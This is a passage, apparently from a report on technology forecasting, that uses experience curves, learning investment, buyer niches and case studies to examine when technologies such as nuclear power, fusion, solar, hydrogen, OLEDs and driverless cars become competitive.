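The United States had the largest nuclear programme and the worst experience with costs. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, utilities ordered reactors much larger than any then in service, and few of the plants shared a complete design. Regulators tightened safety rules during construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and crews had to redo finished work. Plants that would once have taken five or six years to build took ten or more, and interest accumulated throughout. Much of the extra money went on engineering, supervision and labour at the site, and a better reactor or turbine would have done little to reduce those costs. The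 result was the two- to threefold rise in the cost of nuclear electricity that Farmer and Lafond describe.

France avoided many of these mistakes. One state-owned utility ordered a single type of reactor in long series and brought more than 50 into service in about two decades. Costs rose much less than in the United States, but the last reactors still cost more per kilowatt than the first. Malhotra nevertheless counts France among the countries where centralised, continuous programmes achieved some cost reductions. Both can be true if costs fell while crews repeated a design and jumped when the utility moved to a larger one.

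South Korea is the usual counter-example, because its builders repeated a standard reactor design and the reported construction cost per kilowatt fell. Critics object that the figures come from the industry and leave out interest during construction, which was a large part of the American cost problem. Malhotra accepts that costs fell in South Korea, though by less than they did for solar modules or LEDs. It is also uncertain how much of that experience another country could use, since each has its own safety rules and approval process.

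The model of linked parts cannot produce rising costs, because its engineer rejects every change that makes the product more expensive. Nuclear builders could not reject a change that a regulator required. Complexity probably made each required change more expensive, since moving a pipe might also mean moving cables, supports and walls, but the rise needed a cause outside the design. A forecaster who knew in 1965 that reactors were complex could reasonably have predicted slow learning, but would have had to forecast politics as well to predict that costs would double or triple.

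Wilson and colleagues note that nuclear power grew under strong policy and institutional support, despite having one of the lowest experience rates in their sample. A technology with a low experience rate can therefore still arrive, but somebody has to keep paying the extra cost.

### How far to trust the traits

Malhotra and Schmidt placed their technologies on the grid after it was clear which ones had become cheap. Someone who has watched solar prices collapse may naturally call a solar module simple, although it is a semiconductor device that took decades of physics to develop. The review calls for a "systematic and replicable" way to score technologies. When Roberts interviewed Malhotra and Schmidt, they were trying to score complexity by computer from the text of patents, and Malhotra called customisation "the tricky one".

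Twelve technologies in nine boxes are also too few for a strong test. One or two cases per box can illustrate a theory, but a single surprising technology would change the picture. The traits overlap too, since large technologies tend to be complex. Among the consumer and industrial products that Wilson and colleagues examined, unit cost accounted for 77% of the variation in the number of parts. A forecaster therefore learns less from finding that a technology is both large and complex than from two independent warnings. Wilson and colleagues also measure complexity by counting parts, but in the model of McNerney and colleagues the number of parts has no effect on the long-run rate of cost decline.

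*Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) gives the traits some independent support from a much larger data set, though it measures how fast technologies spread once they are on sale, not how fast their costs fall. Across 1,750 national records covering 112 technologies, complex technologies spread more slowly than simple ones, and customised ones more slowly than standardised ones. Being both complex and customised did not slow a technology's spread significantly beyond the two separate effects. No combination of traits and national conditions explained more than 32% of the variation in speed.

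Greene and colleagues began with 5,990 records and kept those that fit an S-shaped growth curve well. This probably removed many technologies that stalled, so the data are more useful for estimating how quickly successful technologies spread than for predicting which ones succeed.

Redesign can also change these traits. Early wind turbines varied a lot with local conditions, but manufacturers later moved to standard platforms with small adjustments, such as a different blade coating for deserts. Supporters of small modular reactors hope to standardise nuclear power in a similar way by making reactors in factories.

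Whether this works depends on how much more a small reactor costs per kilowatt. Healey's middle estimate is that doubling a reactor's size cuts its cost per kilowatt by about 16%. Replacing one 1,200-megawatt reactor with four of 300 megawatts would therefore raise the cost per kilowatt by about 40%. Building four times as many units gives two extra doublings of experience, which offset this increase only if each cuts the cost by at least 16%. No published rate for nuclear power comes close to that, so factory production would have to change quite radically how reactors are built. But the 14 estimates that Healey collected range from a 41% saving per doubling of size to an 11% increase. If the 11% increase is right, small reactors would be cheaper from the start.

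### Rating the parts separately

A plant's parts get cheaper at different rates, as in the electrolyser example, so it makes sense to assess them one by one. For *Projecting future costs of direct air capture for deep decarbonization*, Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen (2023) interviewed experts about the complexity and customisation of each component of a capture plant. They used the answers to give each component its own experience rate, then simulated many cost paths to get a range.

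The published version, *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture* (2024), takes the rates from mature technologies with similar traits and checks the method against known outcomes. It projects that one design will cost $341 per tonne of carbon dioxide removed, with a 90% range of $226 to $544, once the world can capture a billion tonnes a year. The projections for the other two designs are $371 and $374. These differences are small compared with the ranges, so the method gives a usable rough estimate of the likely cost but doesn't show which design will be cheapest.

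### Where fusion falls

A forecaster has to infer fusion's position from plans and from the physics.

| Trait | Solar module | Fission plant | Fusion plant (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one unit | A few hundred watts | Often about 1,000 megawatts | 50 to 400 megawatts for the first plants |
| Design complexity | Simple | Complex | Complex |
| Customisation | Standardised | Adapted to site and national rules | Probably less than fission, if one design wins |

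Of the three traits, complexity is the clearest in fusion. In a tokamak, a thicker lithium lining makes more tritium but pushes the magnets further from the plasma, which weakens the magnetic field confining it. The designer then needs stronger magnets or a larger plasma, and a larger plasma needs a larger vessel and building. Fusion is complex by Schmidt's test because changing one part means changing several others. Engineers don't fully know how the parts affect each other, since nobody has run a lining that replaces the tritium the reactor burns.

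Customisation is more favourable for fusion. A fusion plant would burn the same fuel everywhere, unlike a biomass plant, and a developer could in principle sell identical copies. For now, though, companies are pursuing tokamaks, lasers and pulsed magnetic fields, and building one type teaches them little about how to build another cheaply.

The costs of some components could fall much faster than those of the plant as a whole. A tokamak needs a set of nearly identical magnets, which a factory can make in series. A laser plant would use up a fuel target with every shot. At the yield of NIF's 2025 record and 116 shots a second, it would need ten million targets a day, which is enough for mass production. With 40% efficient turbines, each shot would yield a little under one kilowatt-hour of electricity, worth about four cents at the average cost of new solar power. Each target would have to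 cost a small fraction of that.

As with electrolysers, the parts whose costs fall slowly limit how fast the whole plant gets cheaper. Suppose that factory-made parts account for a third of a fusion plant's cost and get 15% cheaper with each doubling, while the building, vessel and site work get 3% cheaper. The first doubling cuts the cost of the whole plant by 7%. If site work instead gets 5% more expensive each time, as it might if fusion repeated fission's history, the cut is less than 2%. In this example, the plant's experience rate depends more on construction, the part fusion has most in common with fission, than on the magnets and lasers that get most of the attention.

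On this evidence, a reasonable starting assumption for fusion is an experience rate between 0 and 10%, with some chance that it is negative. A developer who assumes solar's 23% should be able to identify which parts of the plant will be mass-produced and show that they make up most of the cost.

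## Counting the doublings left and who pays for them

With an experience rate, even a borrowed one, a forecaster can work out how much production a technology still needs before it reaches its threshold. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 1 minus the experience rate, so

doublings needed = ln(gap) / −ln(1 − experience rate)

A technology that costs four times the threshold needs 6.2 doublings at a 20% learning rate, because ln(4) / −ln(0.8) = 1.386 / 0.223. At 10% it needs 13.2, and at 2% it needs 68.6.

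Halving the learning rate only about doubles the number of doublings needed, but each doubling takes as much production as all previous production combined. The table starts from a single unit.

| Experience rate | Doublings | Total units | Years at 44% growth | Years at 23% growth | Years at 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.2 | 74 | 12 | 21 | 88 |
| 10% | 13.2 | 9,100 | 25 | 44 | 187 |
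| 2% | 68.6 | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 130 | 230 | 975 |

If cumulative production grows by a fraction g each year, one doubling takes ln(2) / ln(1 + g) years. The first two growth rates come from Way and colleagues, who found that the energy supplied by solar cells grew by 44% a year for 30 years, and wind energy by 23%. Solar and wind plants last for decades, so their yearly output is a rough stand-in for cumulative production. The 130 years in the bottom row is impossible, because no market could absorb that many units of anything.

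The number of doublings left depends on both the cost gap and how fast the cost falls. The IEA's *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (2000) compares two German cases. Solar heating for swimming pools started at more than ten times its break-even cost and got 30% cheaper per doubling. Wind turbines started at twice their break-even cost and got 8% cheaper per doubling. By the formula, the turbines needed about 8.3 doublings and the pool heaters about 6.5, even though the turbines started much closer to break-even.

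If fusion's first plant cost four times the threshold, closing the gap would take the 9,100 plants in the table, even at a 10% learning rate, the top of the range suggested earlier. At 400 megawatts each, those plants would generate about as much electricity as the whole world did in 2025. A hundred plants, a more plausible number, would be 6.6 doublings, enough to close a twofold cost gap at a 10% rate or a 1.4-fold gap at 5%. Fusion can therefore become competitive only if its first plants cost little more than the competition, or if its costs fall faster than those of any similar technology.

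### What the early buyers overpay

Until a technology reaches its threshold, someone pays more for each unit than the alternative costs. The IEA calls this extra cost a learning investment because it pays for the experience that makes later units cheaper.

Costs here are in multiples of the threshold price. At a 20% learning rate the exponent ω is −0.322, so unit number n costs 4 × n^−0.322. The first unit costs 4, so its buyer overpays by 3. The second costs 3.2, an overpayment of 2.2. The learning investment is the sum of these overpayments until the cost reaches 1, at about the 74th unit.

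| Units | Overpayment, in threshold-priced units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 |
| 3–4 | 3.4 |
| 5–8 | 4.8 |
| 9–16 | 6.3 |
| 17–32 | 7.0 |
| 33–64 | 5.0 |
| 65–74 | 0.2 |
| Total | 31.9 |

More than half the money goes to units 9 to 64, each only moderately overpriced. A government that pays for only the first few units covers less than a third of the total.

For long runs it is easier to take the area under the curve. If N is the number of units at which cost reaches the threshold, the overpayment is approximately

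(N − gap) / (1 + ω) − N + 1

At a 20% experience rate, N is 74.2 and the overpayment comes to 30 threshold-priced units, slightly below the exact sum. At 10%, ω is −0.152, N is 9,138, and the overpayment is about 1,600 units. Halving the experience rate therefore makes the overpayment about fifty times larger.

The learning investment in dollars depends on what one unit costs. A 400-megawatt fusion plant at the $4,000 per kilowatt that Spitzer and colleagues treat as roughly competitive would cost $1.6 billion. If the first plant cost four times that much, the learning investment would be about $50 billion at a 20% learning rate and $2.6 trillion at 10%. If the first plant cost only twice as much, the investment at 10% would drop to about $26 billion, or the price of 16 competitive plants. Halving the cost of the first plant at the design stage may therefore do more for fusion than decades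 of subsidised building.

These totals also depend on where the count starts. If the price is still four times too high after 10 units instead of after one, every figure is ten times larger.

### Who will pay today's price

The calculation treats everyone who buys above the threshold as overpaying, but some buyers have no cheaper alternative. Suppose that in the 20% example a few customers would pay 2.5 times the threshold for up to 16 units. Only the first four units cost more than that, and a subsidy of 2.6 times the threshold covers the difference. The next 12 need no subsidy. The remaining 58 need 12.2, so the total subsidy is about 15 instead of 32. If a second group would pay 1.6 times the threshold for those 58 units, they would need almost no subsidy, and the total would fall to about 2.6.

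This gives a forecaster an early signal. If a technology has some buyers at today's price and others waiting at slightly lower prices, sales can pay for much of its learning. Without such buyers, a government or a patient investor has to pay for all of it. If nobody pays, the result is what the IEA calls a lock-out.

In 1989 the Japanese researcher Tsuchiya estimated how much solar power different groups would buy and at what price, and the IEA reproduces the figures. Remote places that ran diesel generators would pay about 75 yen per kilowatt-hour, but they needed only about 30 megawatts. Offices and public buildings would pay 34 yen and bring the total to 4,430 megawatts. Homes would pay 29 yen and bring it to about 26,000. Few customers would pay more than 34 yen, so someone had to finance the drop from 75 yen to 34 before the larger markets would buy.

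### Solar's chain of buyers

Satellites were the first market for solar cells, but they needed very few. On Our World in Data's figures, everything the industry had made by 1976 would have cost only about $32 million at that year's price. The early doublings were cheap because cumulative production was still so small.

In the 1970s, companies began selling solar cells for offshore oil platforms, navigation buoys, remote telephone relays and pipelines that needed a small current to prevent corrosion. The alternative was often to send a boat or helicopter with fresh batteries. Japanese electronics firms put small cells into pocket calculators.

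The Japanese government then paid for part of the next fall in price. From 1993 its roof programme subsidised home systems, and by the late 1990s the subsidy was half the difference between the actual price and a target of $3 a watt. Utilities had to buy surplus electricity at the retail price. The price of a complete system fell from over $30 a watt to about $8 by 1998. The government had spent about $200 million by then, and the IEA estimated that householders and utilities had put in another $300 million of learning investment.

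Germany's electricity customers paid for a larger step through their bills. A 1991 law made utilities buy renewable electricity at 90% of the average retail price, which was enough for wind but far too little for solar. A new law in 2000 guaranteed solar producers about 0.51 euros per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, roughly six times as much, with lower rates for plants built later. By 2010 Germany was installing more than 7 gigawatts of solar a year.

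Chinese manufacturers built much of the capacity to supply this demand. Prices fell unevenly. *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance* attributes a plateau around 2008 to a shortage of purified silicon, and the sharp drop that followed to overproduction by new factories. China introduced its own national solar tariff in 2011 and became the largest market two years later. Nemet, who studies how solar became cheap, lists niche markets, strong policy support and repeated scaling-up among the causes, and this sequence shows all three.

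The IEA's 2000 analysis can be used to test the doublings method. It put the threshold for modules at $0.50 a watt and calculated that, at a 20% learning rate, the industry would reach it after about 200 gigawatts of cumulative production and another $60 billion of learning investment. The industry had sold about 0.8 gigawatts by 1997, which left eight doublings. Solar actually took 2.2 years per doubling, so eight doublings would take about 18 years, until 2015. In late-1990s money, the module price was about $0.56 a watt in 2013 and $0.24 in 2019, so it crossed the threshold at about the predicted time.

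The method predicted the number of doublings well but their timing badly. The IEA's main break-even date was 2025, assuming growth of 15% a year. That was too early even on its own assumptions, since eight doublings at 15% take about 40 years. If growth doubled, the date moved to 2015. The learning investment was also uncertain, because learning rates of 18% and 22% fitted the same price data but implied investments of $120 billion and $40 billion respectively.

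### Announced and built

Developers announce large amounts of green hydrogen capacity, which would use renewable electricity to split water, but the planned total for a given year falls sharply as that year approaches. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, Odenweller and Ueckerdt tracked 190 projects and found that developers finished only 7% of the capacity announced for 2023 on schedule. The share has since fallen to 4%. In *Hydrogen project evaluation*, Ueckerdt reports that 0.5 gigawatts of electrolysers came into service in a year for which developers had announced 12.5 gigawatts only a year earlier.

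The plans for 2030 are shrinking too. In 2024 the IEA counted projects that could produce 49 million tonnes of low-emissions hydrogen a year by then, a category that also includes hydrogen from fossil fuels with carbon capture. A year later the figure was 37 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Clean hydrogen growth slows but expansion continues*. The IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* puts it at 27 million, of which developers have committed to 4.3 million. Production of low-emissions hydrogen in 2025 was almost 1 million tonnes, in a total hydrogen market of more than 100 million.

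The main thing low-emissions hydrogen lacks is buyers. Customers signed agreements for about 1.7 million tonnes in 2025, but only about 20% of that volume came with firm commitments, and the IEA calls demand "the crucial missing piece". Outside China, low-emissions hydrogen will probably stay more expensive than ordinary hydrogen for years. The two are chemically identical, so a refinery gains little by paying extra unless a regulation or a customer rewards it. Solar cells, by contrast, worked better on buoys than the alternative did.

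Even so, installed electrolyser capacity for hydrogen doubled in 2025 to just over 4 gigawatts, with nearly three quarters of the additions in China. Because the total is so small, each doubling still requires little new capacity. The IEA warns that more than 100 gigawatts of announced electrolysers could fail to be operating by 2030 without investment decisions soon. Building them would add between four and five doublings, enough to cut the cost of the stack by about 65% at the 20% learning rate that Atouife and Jenkins use. A forecaster who includes the announced capacity in an experience curve would be counting cost reductions from projects that nobody has agreed to fund.

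Carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide at a factory or power station and buries it, has been through this cycle before. According to Global CCS Institute's *GSR 2025 Executive Summary* (2025), the capacity of all projects, operating and planned, fell from about 150 million tonnes a year early in the 2010s to about 60 million later in the decade. It then rose to 513 million by 2025. Of that, 64 million tonnes were operating and another 44 million were under construction, according to the trade magazine JPT. Global CCS Institute's *Global Status of CCS 2026* (2026) counts 113 projects in operation, up from 77, but their capacity has grown only to 68 million tonnes. Unless the institute changed how it counts, the added projects were mostly small. The capacity operating today is less than half of what was planned or operating over a decade ago.

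Carbon capture had early customers, because oil companies buy carbon dioxide to push more oil out of old fields, but Way and colleagues report that costs have not declined in 50 years of this use. At an experience rate of zero, the formula has no solution, because no number of doublings closes the gap, however much customers buy.

Concentrating solar power, which uses mirrors to heat a fluid and drive a turbine, lost its buyers to cheaper solar panels. In 2009 a group of mostly German companies launched Desertec, a plan to supply about 15% of Europe's electricity by 2050, largely from such plants in North African and Middle Eastern deserts. Most of the companies had left by the end of 2014. Spain built about 2.3 gigawatts of plants under a generous tariff and stopped when the government withdrew it. The world had about 7 gigawatts at the end of 2024, as much capacity as solar module makers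 shipped every four days in 2025. The plants had the advantage of being able to store heat for the evening, but batteries have been getting cheaper too.

### Does production make things cheap, or the reverse?

All of this assumes that buying more makes a product cheaper. Nordhaus argued in 2014 that much of the apparent effect could run the other way, because people buy more of a product when its price falls for some other reason. Lafond and colleagues set out his model. Cost falls at a rate a each year whatever happens, and also falls with cumulative production, with exponent −b. Demand grows at a rate d each year, and grows further when the price drops, by an amount that depends on the elasticity ε. A forecaster who ignores the yearly trend and fits an ordinary experience curve will then find the exponent

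−(a + b × d) / (a × ε + d)

Suppose experience has no effect on cost, so b = 0. Cost falls by 0.10 a year in logarithms because of advances elsewhere, demand grows by 0.10 a year, and ε is 1. The fitted exponent is −0.10 / 0.20 = −0.5, an experience rate of 29%. The curve would fit the data well, but a government that subsidised production because of it would waste its money.

The objection matters less for a forecaster than for whoever pays, because the fitted curve goes wrong only when someone deliberately speeds production up.

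Peacetime data can rarely settle the question. The American wartime production data studied by Lafond and colleagues are better evidence, because military need set demand and because output rose and then fell. Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling.

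They assembled three sets of records: monthly labour hours for 152 series of ships, aircraft and vehicles, early and late unit costs for 523 products, and monthly contract prices for branches of the War Department. For each set they estimated how much cost changed with cumulative production and how much with time alone. The experience rates below follow from their fitted exponents.

| Records | Experience rate, ignoring time | Experience rate, allowing for time | Share of cost decline credited to experience |
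|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 67% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 46% |

Averaged over the three sets, experience accounts for about half of the price decline. Our World in Data summarizes the study as showing that cumulative experience drove the decline, which omits the other half of the explanation.

The evidence has several weak points. The largest share credited to experience comes from data on labour hours, which omit materials and machinery. The contract-price result rests on seven series, narrowly misses statistical significance, and disappears if each branch has its own time trend. Nobody recorded how much of each product factories had made before the war, so Lafond and colleagues estimated it, and other plausible estimates raise the share credited to time to as much as 70%. They also had no product-level figures for research spending.

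It is unclear what explains the time trend. In the labour data it is a 23% fall in hours every year, much faster than productivity normally grows in peacetime. New machinery and government research for the war effort probably explain some of it, and neither was free or independent of demand. The factories also mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers, whereas makers of solar modules and electrolysers keep changing theirs. Results varied a great deal between products, so the average is a poor guide to any single one.

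If the half-and-half split between experience and time holds for a new technology, rushing it costs more than the learning-investment formula implies. In the example with a gap of 4 and a 20% rate, the technology reaches its threshold in 16 years if cumulative production grows by 30% a year. A subsidy that doubles the logarithmic growth rate would halve the wait to 8 years if experience caused all of the cost decline, and buyers would still overpay by 30 units. If time causes half of the decline, the wait is 11 years, cumulative production has to reach about 310 units instead of 74, and the overpayment triples to about 95.

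## Testing the signals on technologies chosen before the outcome was known

The cases so far suggest five signals that a technology is on its way. Testing them fairly takes technologies that someone listed before the outcome was clear. The signals are:

1. The main measure improves fast enough to close the gap within a couple of decades.
2. Every binding threshold is getting closer, including those with no graph.
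3. Producers can make the technology in small, repeatable units.
4. Some buyers will pay today's price.
5. The predicted arrival date holds.

### Thirteen technologies that improved before anyone sold them

Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, studied 13 technologies whose cost or performance improved a great deal while nobody was producing them commercially. They chose the technologies for their progress, not their success, so the list is a fairer test than a collection of products on sale. The improvements are also hard to explain with Wright's law, since there was no production to learn from. Funk and Magee credit deliberate research that created new materials, changed the process for making a material, or made the features of a device smaller, as chip makers do with transistors.

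In a later article, *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* in Issues in Science and Technology, Funk names eight of these technologies and the main reason each improved. In the technologies' names, "organic" means carbon-based. Quantum dots are crystals a few nanometres across, whose size determines the colour of the light they emit. A Josephson junction is a very fast switch made of two superconductors with a thin barrier between them. Resistive memory stores each bit as the electrical resistance of a thin film.

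Laboratory records show how fast some of the eight technologies improved. The best organic solar cell turned about 3% of sunlight into electricity in 2001 and about 11% in 2012, an improvement of about 12% a year. Quantum-dot solar cells went from about 3% to almost 9% between 2010 and 2013, or 35% a year. Organic transistors improved faster than either.

| Technology | Main source of improvement | Position by 2026 |
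|---|---|---|
| Organic displays (OLEDs) | New materials | Wide use in phones |
| Resistive memory | Smaller features | Built into some microcontrollers, but has not displaced flash storage |
| Quantum-dot displays | New materials | Dots adjust the colour in many televisions, while screens whose dots make the light themselves are still prototypes |
| Quantum computers | New materials | For sale and for rent, mostly to researchers |
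| Organic solar cells | New materials | Small sales of flexible films |
| Organic transistors | New materials | A few niche products, such as flexible e-paper |
| Quantum-dot solar cells | New materials | Laboratory only |
| Josephson-junction processors | Smaller features | Laboratory only |

One of the eight technologies is in wide use, and a second, resistive memory, is competitive for some buyers. Quantum-dot displays are a third success if televisions that use the dots to colour their light are counted. Three others are on sale but have not clearly beaten an alternative, and two have never been used outside the laboratory.

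OLEDs have arrived in phones but are still arriving in laptops and remain a minority on larger screens. Phone makers took 894 million OLED panels in 2025, and the research firm Counterpoint expects the number to fall to 829 million in 2026 because a shortage of memory chips and rising costs have held back phone production, according to 황 (2026), in *스마트폰 OLED 출하량 올해 7.3%↓…삼성디스플레이 1위 유지*. For screens of ten inches or more, IT之家's *Omdia预测：10"及以上OLED出货量2026年有望逆势增长18.8%* (2026) gives a forecast of 38.8 million OLED panels in 2026, against 879 million liquid-crystal ones, or about 4%.

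The list was not completely blind, because its two clear successes, OLED displays and resistive memory, were on sale before Funk and Magee published, even though the progress they studied came before production. Pioneer sold car stereos with OLED displays from 1997, Samsung was putting them in phones by 2010, and Panasonic was shipping microcontrollers with resistive memory in 2013. Four of the eight technologies had almost no sales in 2015 and have not become competitive in the eleven years since: organic transistors, quantum-dot solar cells, Josephson-junction processors and self-emitting quantum-dot screens.

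### A false alarm: organic transistors

A factory could in principle print organic transistors onto plastic, which would make cheap, bendable screens possible. The usual measure of their performance is mobility, or how easily electric charge moves through the material. In 1986 a Japanese team made an organic transistor with a mobility of about 0.00001 square centimetres per volt-second. By 1997 an American team had reached 1.5. Mobility had doubled 17 times in 11 years, or once every eight months, more than twice as fast as the triple product rose in fusion's best decades.

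The threshold was also known. Amorphous silicon, which drove the pixels in most flat screens at the time, has a mobility of 0.5 to 1. Organic transistors passed that threshold in 1997, so anyone watching the curve would have expected products within a few years.

Organic transistors hardly reached the market. Many of the materials degraded in air, and transistors on the same sheet varied too much. Plastic Logic, a British company, announced an e-reader with organic transistors in January 2010 and cancelled it that August. Meanwhile, screen makers who wanted something better than amorphous silicon turned to metal oxides, which have a mobility of around 10 cm²/V·s and could be made in existing factories without rebuilding them. Sharp began mass-producing metal-oxide screens in 2012.

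Organic transistors met a real threshold for mobility, but stability and uniformity also limited them, and no well-known graphs tracked those properties. The mobility target then rose about tenfold once metal oxides appeared.

### A late arrival: driverless cars

Driverless cars looked for years like a receding technology because companies kept missing the dates they predicted for them. At the 1939 New York World's Fair, General Motors showed a model of the automated motorways it imagined for 1960. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel in ride-hailing service by 2021, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

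Firms that had promised self-driving cars began to leave the field. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, shut down in 2022. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. It gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 by February 2026, which is three doublings in 21 months. Wide use is still a long way off. Uber alone handled about 36 million trips a day in 2025, over 600 times as many as Waymo.

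Brin predicted a date of 2017. If arrival means the Phoenix service of 2020, the date moved three years in the eight years after his prediction, a forecast slip of 0.38. If it means paid service in five cities, which Waymo had by 2025, the date moved eight years in thirteen, a slip of 0.62. Fusion's slip since 2000 is about the same, so a forecaster who had only the dates could not have told driverless cars from fusion.

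The reports that companies testing self-driving cars in California had to file gave better evidence. They counted how often a human had to take over from the software. Google's cars drove about 1,240 miles between takeovers in the state's first report, which ran to late 2015, and Waymo's drove about 30,000 in 2020, 24 times as far. The measure has faults, since each company decided what to count and where to drive, but it did keep improving as the dates went by.

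Riders were also easier to sell to than the buyers fusion will need. A rider can pay for a single trip across San Francisco, and a 2025 study by the fare-comparison app Obi found that Waymo's riders were paying 30–40% more than Uber's or Lyft's. Waymo's owner Alphabet and outside investors paid the development costs, which fares did not cover, and put in another $16 billion in early 2026.

### The scores

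The table scores each technology as it looked shortly before its first large sales, or in 2015 if it had none by then. An asterisk marks a score that needs judgement and that a careful person could dispute. "No record" means there is no usable series of dated predictions. Driverless cars are in the table only because of how they turned out, so they are not part of the sample.

| Technology | Rate against gap | All thresholds moving | Small, repeatable units | Paying early buyers | Date holding | Competitive by 2026 |
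|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLED displays | Yes | Yes* | Yes | Yes | No record | Yes |
| Resistive memory | Yes* | Yes* | Yes | Yes | No | For some uses |
| Quantum-dot displays (self-emitting) | Yes | No* | Yes | No | No record | No |
| Quantum computers | No* | Yes* | No* | Yes* | No record | No* |
| Organic solar cells | No* | No* | Yes | Yes* | No record | No |
| Organic transistors | Yes | No* | Yes | No* | No | No |
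| Quantum-dot solar cells | Yes* | No* | Yes | No | No record | No |
| Josephson-junction processors | Yes* | No* | No* | No | No record | No |
| Driverless cars | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | Yes | No | For some riders |

Quantum computers are the hardest case to score. The largest chips went from nine qubits, the basic units of quantum information, in Google's 2015 experiments to 1,121 at IBM in 2023, which is growth of about 60% a year in logarithmic terms. A common yardstick is the number of qubits needed to break a standard 2,048-bit encryption key, which a 2019 estimate put at 20 million. At that growth rate, getting there from nine qubits would take 24 years. By 2025 better algorithms had cut the estimate to under a million, lowering the threshold by a factor of more than 20 without any new hardware. Qubits must also meet a separate threshold for error rates.

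The efficiency of organic solar cells rose about 12% a year, but the price of the silicon modules they had to compete with fell almost as fast.

### What the signals missed

Most of the failures lost to a rival technology that kept improving. Silicon modules beat both of the newer kinds of solar cell, metal oxides beat organic transistors, and ordinary silicon chips left little demand for Josephson junctions. Resistive memory was adopted in microcontrollers but not in storage, where flash memory kept getting cheaper. In 2010, Hewlett-Packard said its own version would be on the market by 2013 as a replacement for flash, but it never sold one. None of the five signals measures how fast the competition is improving unless the forecaster includes that in the gap.

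The signals are also harder to apply when a technology succeeds in a different use from the one expected. Quantum dots reached millions of homes as a film that improves the colour of a television's backlight. Josephson junctions didn't replace the transistor, but Google and IBM build their qubits from them. A forecaster in 2015 would have got a different answer by scoring "quantum dots" than by scoring "screens that emit light from quantum dots", though either was a sensible choice.

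The signals also don't show which companies will make money. According to TechNews' *行動 OLED 獲利兩樣情 僅兩大韓廠賺錢中廠全虧* (2026), only Samsung Display and LG Display made a profit on OLED panels for mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, and the five Chinese suppliers lost money even as their shipments surged. Investors who picked the right technology, whether OLED or driverless cars, could easily have picked the wrong company.

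### Predicting improvement from patents

The first signal needs a rate of improvement. Where nobody has measured one, patents may provide a substitute. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement* (Benson and Magee, 2015) combined the importance of a technology's patents, judged by how often later patents cite them, with how recent they are. This combination had a correlation of 0.76 with measured improvement rates. The number of patents did not help predict those rates. *Patents forecast technological change* (MIT News) gives the example of 3D printing, which had only 300 to 500 patents but was improving as fast as semiconductors, which had about 150,000.

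Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, found that centrality, the measure Singh and colleagues used, was a better predictor. They tested candidate predictors by repeatedly fitting them to some of 30 technologies and predicting the improvement rates of the others. A technology improves faster if its inventors build on patents that are central to the citation network. Centrality accounted for 64% of the variation in improvement rates.

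Explaining 64% of the variance is impressive for a method that needs no engineering data, but the remaining error is large. The measured rates span a factor of 54, which implies a standard deviation of about 1 in the logarithm of the rate. The unexplained part then has a standard deviation of about 0.6, or a factor of 1.8. If the predicted rate is 20% a year and the technology has to improve tenfold, the central estimate is 11.5 years, but anywhere from 6 to 21 years is within one standard deviation.

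Singh and colleagues estimated that their 1,757 technologies improve at rates from about 2% a year, for devices that treat skin and remove hair, to more than 200% a year, for some kinds of software. Over 80% improve by less than 25% a year. A forecaster should therefore be a little suspicious of a claim that a new technology improves 50% a year, and check whether the figure covers the whole product or only one flattering measure.

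In 2015, Benson and Magee forecast how 11 emerging technologies would progress over the next ten years and put nuclear fusion among the slower ones. That period has ended, and the fusion prediction was right for the triple product of tokamaks but wrong for the gain of laser fusion.

### Why improvement is not arrival

Even a perfect estimate of the improvement rate would leave most of the question unanswered. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) compared rates of improvement and adoption for 18 products in the United States, from the car to the DVD player. It matched each product to its core technology and measured how quickly the product reached 10% of its potential buyers. Products whose technology improved faster tended to spread faster, with a correlation of 0.53. In the paper's fullest model, a product whose technology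 improved by ten percentage points more per year spread about 24% faster at the start. The relationship weakened later, and it was no longer statistically significant for the stage between 30% and 50% of potential buyers.

Five of the products ran on the same technology, the electric motor, which improved by 2.9% a year. The refrigerator took 13 years to reach 10% of American households, the clothes dryer 19, the washing machine 26, the air conditioner 28 and the dishwasher 50. The improvement rate can't explain any of that difference, because it was the same for all five. The number of transistors on laptop processors grew 36% a year, five times as fast as car engines improved, yet laptops took slightly longer than cars to reach 10% of households.

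All 18 products eventually reached more than half of their market, so the results describe only how quickly successes spread. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample with the same limit. They found that 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, spread along S-shaped curves of much the same form. Their method can forecast any technology that follows such a curve, but a forecaster looking at quantum-dot solar cells needs to know whether they will follow one. Even for solar power, which has plainly arrived, their 90% range for 2050 is 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours a year.

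### A second list, from a magazine

Funk's later article includes another sample chosen in advance. Between 2001 and 2005, *MIT Technology Review* published lists of technologies that its editors expected to be breakthroughs, and Funk looked up the size of their markets about a decade later.

| Annual sales | Number of picks |
|---|---|
| Over $100 billion | 1 |
| $10–50 billion | 3 |
| $5–10 billion | 1 |
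| $1–5 billion | 6 |
| $100 million–$1 billion | 8 |
| Under $100 million | 14 |
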